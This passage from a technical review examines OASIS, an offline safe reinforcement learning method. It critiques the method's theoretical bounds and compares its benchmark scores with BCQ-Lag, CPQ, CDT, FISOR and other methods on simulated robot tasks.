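The bracket contains the same kinds of error as before, but the factor in front is now 20,000 instead of 200. Guaranteeing an excess cost of at most 1 therefore requires a total error of at most 0.00005, and the bound is uninformative once the error reaches 0.005. A better proof is unlikely to remove the extra 1/(1 − γ) in general, since Xu and colleagues constructed a three-state example in which an imitating policy's loss grows at this rate.

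### Errors outside the bound

The theorems don't include the learned cost labels, so the formula would be the same if every generated step had a cost label of 0. Wrong labels could still lead BCQ-Lag away from the data and raise ε_reg, but Assumption 3 only states that some ε_reg exists and gives no way to predict it. Likewise, the bound has no separate term for physically impossible transitions, which distort what BCQ-Lag learns about the consequences of its actions.

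Theorem 2 is in effect a result about imitation, since an agent that copied the generated data perfectly would have an ε_reg of 0 and the best possible guarantee. The theorem doesn't account for how BCQ-Lag weighs cost against reward, although the method relies on this to correct for imperfect data.

Total variation is also a poor measure for continuous actions because it ignores how close two actions are. If π⋆ always steers by 0.100 in some state and the agent always steers by 0.101, their action mismatch there is 1, the same as if they steered in opposite directions. The bound can be small only if both policies choose their actions with some randomness.

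The theorems bound discounted cost, while the experiments measure total cost, and the two can differ widely over a long run. For example, if a car stays within the boundaries for the first 150 steps of a 300-step run and outside them for the last 150, its discounted cost with γ = 0.99 is about 17, which is under a limit of 20, but its total cost is 150.

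## How OASIS performed against other methods

The bounds are too loose to predict how safe an OASIS agent will be, so the main evidence for the method is its scores in simulation. Yao and colleagues compared it with eight other methods on six simulated robot tasks. Every method started from the same recordings.

### The tasks and the recordings

The recordings come from DSRL. To build that benchmark, Liu and colleagues trained expert agents under many different cost limits, recorded their runs, and thinned out the places where many runs had nearly the same cost and reward. The result is more than 75,000 trajectories for 38 tasks in three simulators. (The OASIS paper calls the data OSRL, which in the benchmark is the name of the package of learning algorithms.)

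All six OASIS tasks come from the Bullet-Safety-Gym simulator. A ball, a car and a drone each perform a Circle task, which works like Car-Circle, and a Run task. In Run, the robot earns reward for moving fast in a fixed direction, and a step has a cost of 1 if the robot is outside its lane or over a speed limit. The printed formula takes the maximum of 1 and the number of violations, but it presumably should take the minimum. With the maximum, every step would have a cost of at least 1, and no agent could have scored as well as several did.

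The cost limit in the main comparison is κ = 20 for every task, but the runs differ in length. In Ball-Circle, a run lasts up to 200 steps, so the ball may spend 10% of a full run out of bounds. The same limit allows violations in 20% of the steps in Ball-Run (100 steps) and less than 7% in Car-Circle and Drone-Circle (300 steps).

Yao and colleagues trained on tempting versions of the datasets, in which safe demonstrations are sparse. They show these datasets as scatter plots but don't state the rule they used to remove trajectories. Liu and colleagues, who include several of the OASIS researchers, describe one such rule in the benchmark paper, which discards trajectories that fall in both the lower half of the cost range and the upper half of the reward range. This removes the runs most worth copying, so the remaining safe runs earn little reward and the remaining high-reward runs have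 high cost. Yao and colleagues may have used a similar rule.

Each score below is an average over three training runs with different random seeds. Costs are normalized so that the limit is 1. Rewards are fractions of the highest reward return in the dataset.

### The same algorithm on recorded and generated data

The most informative comparison is between BCQ-Lag trained on the recordings and BCQ-Lag trained on the data that OASIS generates, because the learning algorithm is the same. BCQ-Lag exceeded the cost limit in all six tasks when trained on the recordings, with an average normalized cost of 3.2, but its average cost was under the limit in all six when trained on the generated data.

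In Ball-Circle, this safety reduced the reward only slightly, from 0.76 to 0.70. The normalized cost fell from 2.62 to 0.45, or from about 52 steps out of bounds per run to 9. In Car-Circle, the cost fell from 3.25 to 0.89 and the reward from 0.79 to 0.76.

The result on Drone-Run was much worse. The cost fell from 5.19 to 0.79, but the reward also fell, from 0.76 to 0.13. The reward in this task is mostly for progress, so the drone probably covers only a small part of the distance covered in the best recorded run. It still commits a violation in about 16 of its 200 steps.

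Yao and colleagues attribute BCQ-Lag's failures on the recordings to regularization towards unsafe behaviour. That is plausible, but the tempting cut can't be the whole cause. When Liu and colleagues trained BCQ-Lag on the uncut datasets, its cost, averaged over three different limits, was still too high in five of the same six tasks. Its normalized cost was 2.36 in Ball-Circle and 5.54 in Drone-Run. The uncut datasets contain good safe runs but also many unsafe ones, and BCQ-Lag evidently did not separate them by itself. The OASIS result therefore suggests that concentrating the data on the desired behaviour helps more than merely including it.

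BCQ-Lag had a lower cost and a lower reward in all six tasks when trained on data from the autoencoder baseline (CVAE) than when trained on the recordings. The CVAE largely ignores its condition, so some of the fall in cost may come from replacing and relabelling the data, whatever the condition. But the CVAE agents still exceeded the cost limit in five of the six tasks, by 39% to 231%.

Two easy controls would have made the generator's effect clearer. The first is to imitate only the safe recordings. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, this method was safe in five of these six tasks on the uncut data, but the OASIS comparison includes imitation only of the full set of recordings. Imitating the safe ones would probably earn little reward on tempting data, where the safe runs are few and poor, but we don't know how little. The second control is to imitate the generated data, which would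 show whether it still matters that BCQ-Lag weighs cost against reward once the data are good.

### Against other learning algorithms

Four of the other methods approach the problem quite differently from BCQ-Lag:

- CPQ, which Xu, Zhan and Zhu proposed in 2021, treats actions outside the data as inherently risky and updates its reward estimates only on safe transitions, according to the summary in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025).
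- COptiDICE estimates how much more or less often the best safe policy would produce each recorded state and action, and derives a policy from those corrections.
- CDT, the constrained decision transformer, predicts the next action from the recent history and from target values for reward and cost, much as a language model predicts the next word.
- FISOR uses a diffusion model as its policy and aims for no violations at all.

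The table gives reward first and normalized cost second. Bold marks the agents whose average cost is within the limit.

| Task | OASIS | BCQ-Lag | CPQ | COptiDICE | CDT | FISOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Run | **0.28 / 0.79** | 0.51 / 1.96 | 0.25 / 1.34 | 0.63 / 3.13 | 0.35 / 1.56 | **0.17 / 0.04** |
| Car-Run | **0.85 / 0.02** | 0.96 / 2.31 | 0.63 / 1.43 | **0.90 / 0.28** | **0.96 / 0.67** | **0.85 / 0.15** |
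| Drone-Run | **0.13 / 0.79** | 0.76 / 5.19 | 0.13 / 2.29 | 0.71 / 3.87 | 0.84 / 7.56 | 0.44 / 2.52 |
| Ball-Circle | **0.70 / 0.45** | 0.76 / 2.62 | **0.39 / 0.73** | 0.73 / 2.83 | 0.73 / 1.36 | **0.28 / 0.00** |
| Car-Circle | **0.76 / 0.89** | 0.79 / 3.25 | **0.64 / 0.12** | 0.52 / 3.56 | 0.71 / 2.39 | **0.24 / 0.15** |
| Drone-Circle | **0.60 / 0.25** | 0.88 / 3.90 | 0.01 / 3.16 | **0.35 / 0.12** | 0.17 / 1.08 | **0.49 / 0.02** |

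Yao and colleagues conclude that only OASIS learns policies that are both safe and rewarding. This is fair for all six tasks taken together, because no other method compared keeps its average cost under the limit in every task, and OASIS has the highest reward of any safe agent in five of them.

The claim is too strong when the tasks are considered individually. In Car-Run, CDT, COptiDICE and the CVAE baseline were all safe and earned more than OASIS. In Car-Circle, CPQ earned a respectable 0.64 at a lower cost than OASIS. In Drone-Run, OASIS has the best safe reward only because every other agent broke the cost limit, and its reward was just 0.13. Its clearest wins are in the Circle tasks, especially Ball-Circle, where it earned 0.70 and the next best safe agent earned 0.39.

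CDT's results support the diagnosis that the data cause much of the problem. In Liu and colleagues' tests on the uncut Drone-Run data, CDT's normalized cost averaged 0.79 and its reward 0.63. On the tempting data, its normalized cost was 7.56, or about 151 violations in 200 steps. The two papers normalize reward differently and use different cost limits, but those differences are unlikely to explain such a large increase.

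### A limit that FISOR does not use

FISOR's rewards are low partly because its safety goal is stricter. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) replace the soft constraint on average cost with a requirement of zero violations in every state where that is possible. They call a state feasible if at least one policy could avoid every future violation from there. A car still inside the boundary but moving too fast to stop in time would be in an infeasible state.

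FISOR estimates whether a state is feasible by learning the worst violation that lies ahead under the best available behaviour, rather than by adding up costs. In feasible states, it imitates recorded actions that keep the agent in feasible states, giving more weight to those with higher expected reward. In infeasible states, where a violation is unavoidable, it favours actions that keep the violation small.

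FISOR does not make use of an allowance of 20 violations. In Ball-Circle, it had a cost of 0.00 and a reward of 0.28, while OASIS spent 9 steps per run out of bounds and earned a reward of 0.70. OASIS is clearly better under the rules of the comparison, but an operator who can't accept any violations might prefer FISOR. A fair comparison on that goal would require generating OASIS's data with a cost target of zero.

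Besides the longer training, the only limitation that Yao and colleagues list is that zero violations remain hard to achieve with imperfect demonstrations.

### Averages that hide unsafe agents

OASIS had an average cost under the limit of 1 in Car-Circle and Drone-Run, but at least one of its three agents must have exceeded the limit in each task. The average cost was 0.89 in Car-Circle, with a standard deviation of 0.59, and 0.79 in Drone-Run, with a standard deviation of 0.54. According to the paper, these are deviations over the three seeds. Given those averages, if none of the three costs exceeded 1, the standard deviation could be at most about 0.2 in Car-Circle and about 0.4 in Drone-Run.

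This matters because an operator deploys one agent, not the average of three. Testing all three and discarding the bad one is easy in a simulator, but offline learning is usually chosen because such tests are dangerous. The results on Drone-Circle, Ball-Circle and Car-Run look more reassuring, since even the average plus two standard deviations stays below the limit. Still, three seeds are weak evidence of how often training would produce an unsafe agent.

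### Other datasets and limits

Yao and colleagues repeated the comparison in Ball-Circle and Car-Circle with different cost limits and three more kinds of dataset: full, conservative, and hybrid, the last of which has few runs of medium cost and medium reward. They report that most baselines still failed to learn a safe policy, while OASIS had the highest reward among the safe agents.

This is useful evidence, because a method that worked only on tempting data would solve only half of the mismatch problem. The hybrid dataset is perhaps the most interesting case, because the best safe behaviour may lie in the gap between the recorded clusters, so the generator has to combine pieces from both sides. However, both tasks are Circle tasks, where OASIS also did best in the main comparison. A conservative or hybrid Drone-Run dataset would have been a harder test.

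### How much data the agent needs

Yao and colleagues also varied the amount of training data in Ball-Circle. In their July 2024 preprint, BCQ-Lag still learned a good policy from a generated dataset less than 2% the size of the original. The baselines, which trained on random samples of the original data, got much worse when data were sparse. The project page puts the amount OASIS needs at about 1%.

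An average Bullet-Safety-Gym dataset in DSRL has about 1,800 trajectories, so 2% is about 36. It is striking that so little data can train a usable agent. But the generator had already learned from the full tempting dataset, so OASIS as a whole did not need fewer recordings than the baselines. The experiment shows that the generator can condense a large, mostly unsuitable dataset into a small, suitable one. Testing whether OASIS would work with only 36 recorded runs would require training the generator on those runs as well.

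### Changing the number of denoising steps

Yao and colleagues also tested the method with 10, 20 and 40 denoising steps, where 20 is the standard setting:

| Denoising steps | Ball-Circle reward | Ball-Circle cost | Ball-Run reward | Ball-Run cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.00 |

They call the performance robust. This is true of the reward, which hardly changes, and all six average costs are within the limit. But the costs vary a lot, in no consistent direction. The standard setting has the lowest cost in Ball-Circle and the highest in Ball-Run.

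The spread between seeds doesn't easily explain this, since the standard deviations in Ball-Circle are only 0.10 to 0.14, much less than the difference between 0.45 and 0.99. One possible explanation is that the three agents in each setting shared a generator or a generated dataset. The deviations would then reflect differences in agent training but not random variation in generator training. If so, the main results are less certain than their error margins suggest.

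The Ball-Run result with 40 steps also shows that OASIS can sometimes compete with FISOR at keeping cost very low. Its cost was 0.00 with no deviation between seeds, and its reward was 0.29, compared with 0.17 for FISOR. An operator couldn't have predicted this result, since the same setting brought the cost on Ball-Circle close to the limit.

The paper doesn't report a similar test for the target cost and target reward, which are probably harder to choose than the number of steps.

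### Six tasks, and the later methods

The six tasks are a small part of DSRL. Yao and colleagues tested none of DSRL's driving tasks and left out the two Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks with the four-legged Ant robot. Liu and colleagues found that many algorithms that stay safe in the Bullet Circle tasks fail in almost identical tasks in another simulator, Safety-Gymnasium. They suggest that longer runs with shorter time steps make learning harder there. This could also affect OASIS, because its 32-state segments cover about a third of a Ball-Run trajectory but would cover much less of a longer one.

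According to the public code's instructions, OASIS is compatible with offline safe learning algorithms in general. This is plausible because it outputs an ordinary dataset, but Yao and colleagues trained only BCQ-Lag on that output. A different algorithm might benefit less, particularly if it already learns well from mixed data.

Several later methods seem to work well with the standard DSRL data. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports safe results on 35 of the 38 tasks. *Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) models how the distribution of states and actions depends on the constraint. Unlike an OASIS agent, its policy can adapt to different cost limits.

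In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) report that FOCAL, the most recent method, is safe on every DSRL task they evaluated. FOCAL keeps FISOR's division of states into feasible and infeasible but replaces the diffusion policy with a CVAE, which can produce an action in a single pass. Training pushes actions towards higher estimated reward in feasible states and smaller violations in infeasible ones, while a penalty keeps them close to the recorded actions.

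These results can't be used to rank the methods against OASIS, because its main scores come from tempting datasets and a single cost limit of 20. The choice of data can matter a lot. Zheng and colleagues reported that FISOR was safe on every DSRL task they evaluated, yet its cost on the tempting Drone-Run data was two and a half times the limit. FOCAL might also exceed the limit on tempting data, or it might do well enough to make a separate generator unnecessary. Running it on the recordings and on the datasets that Yao and colleagues have released would help to settle this.
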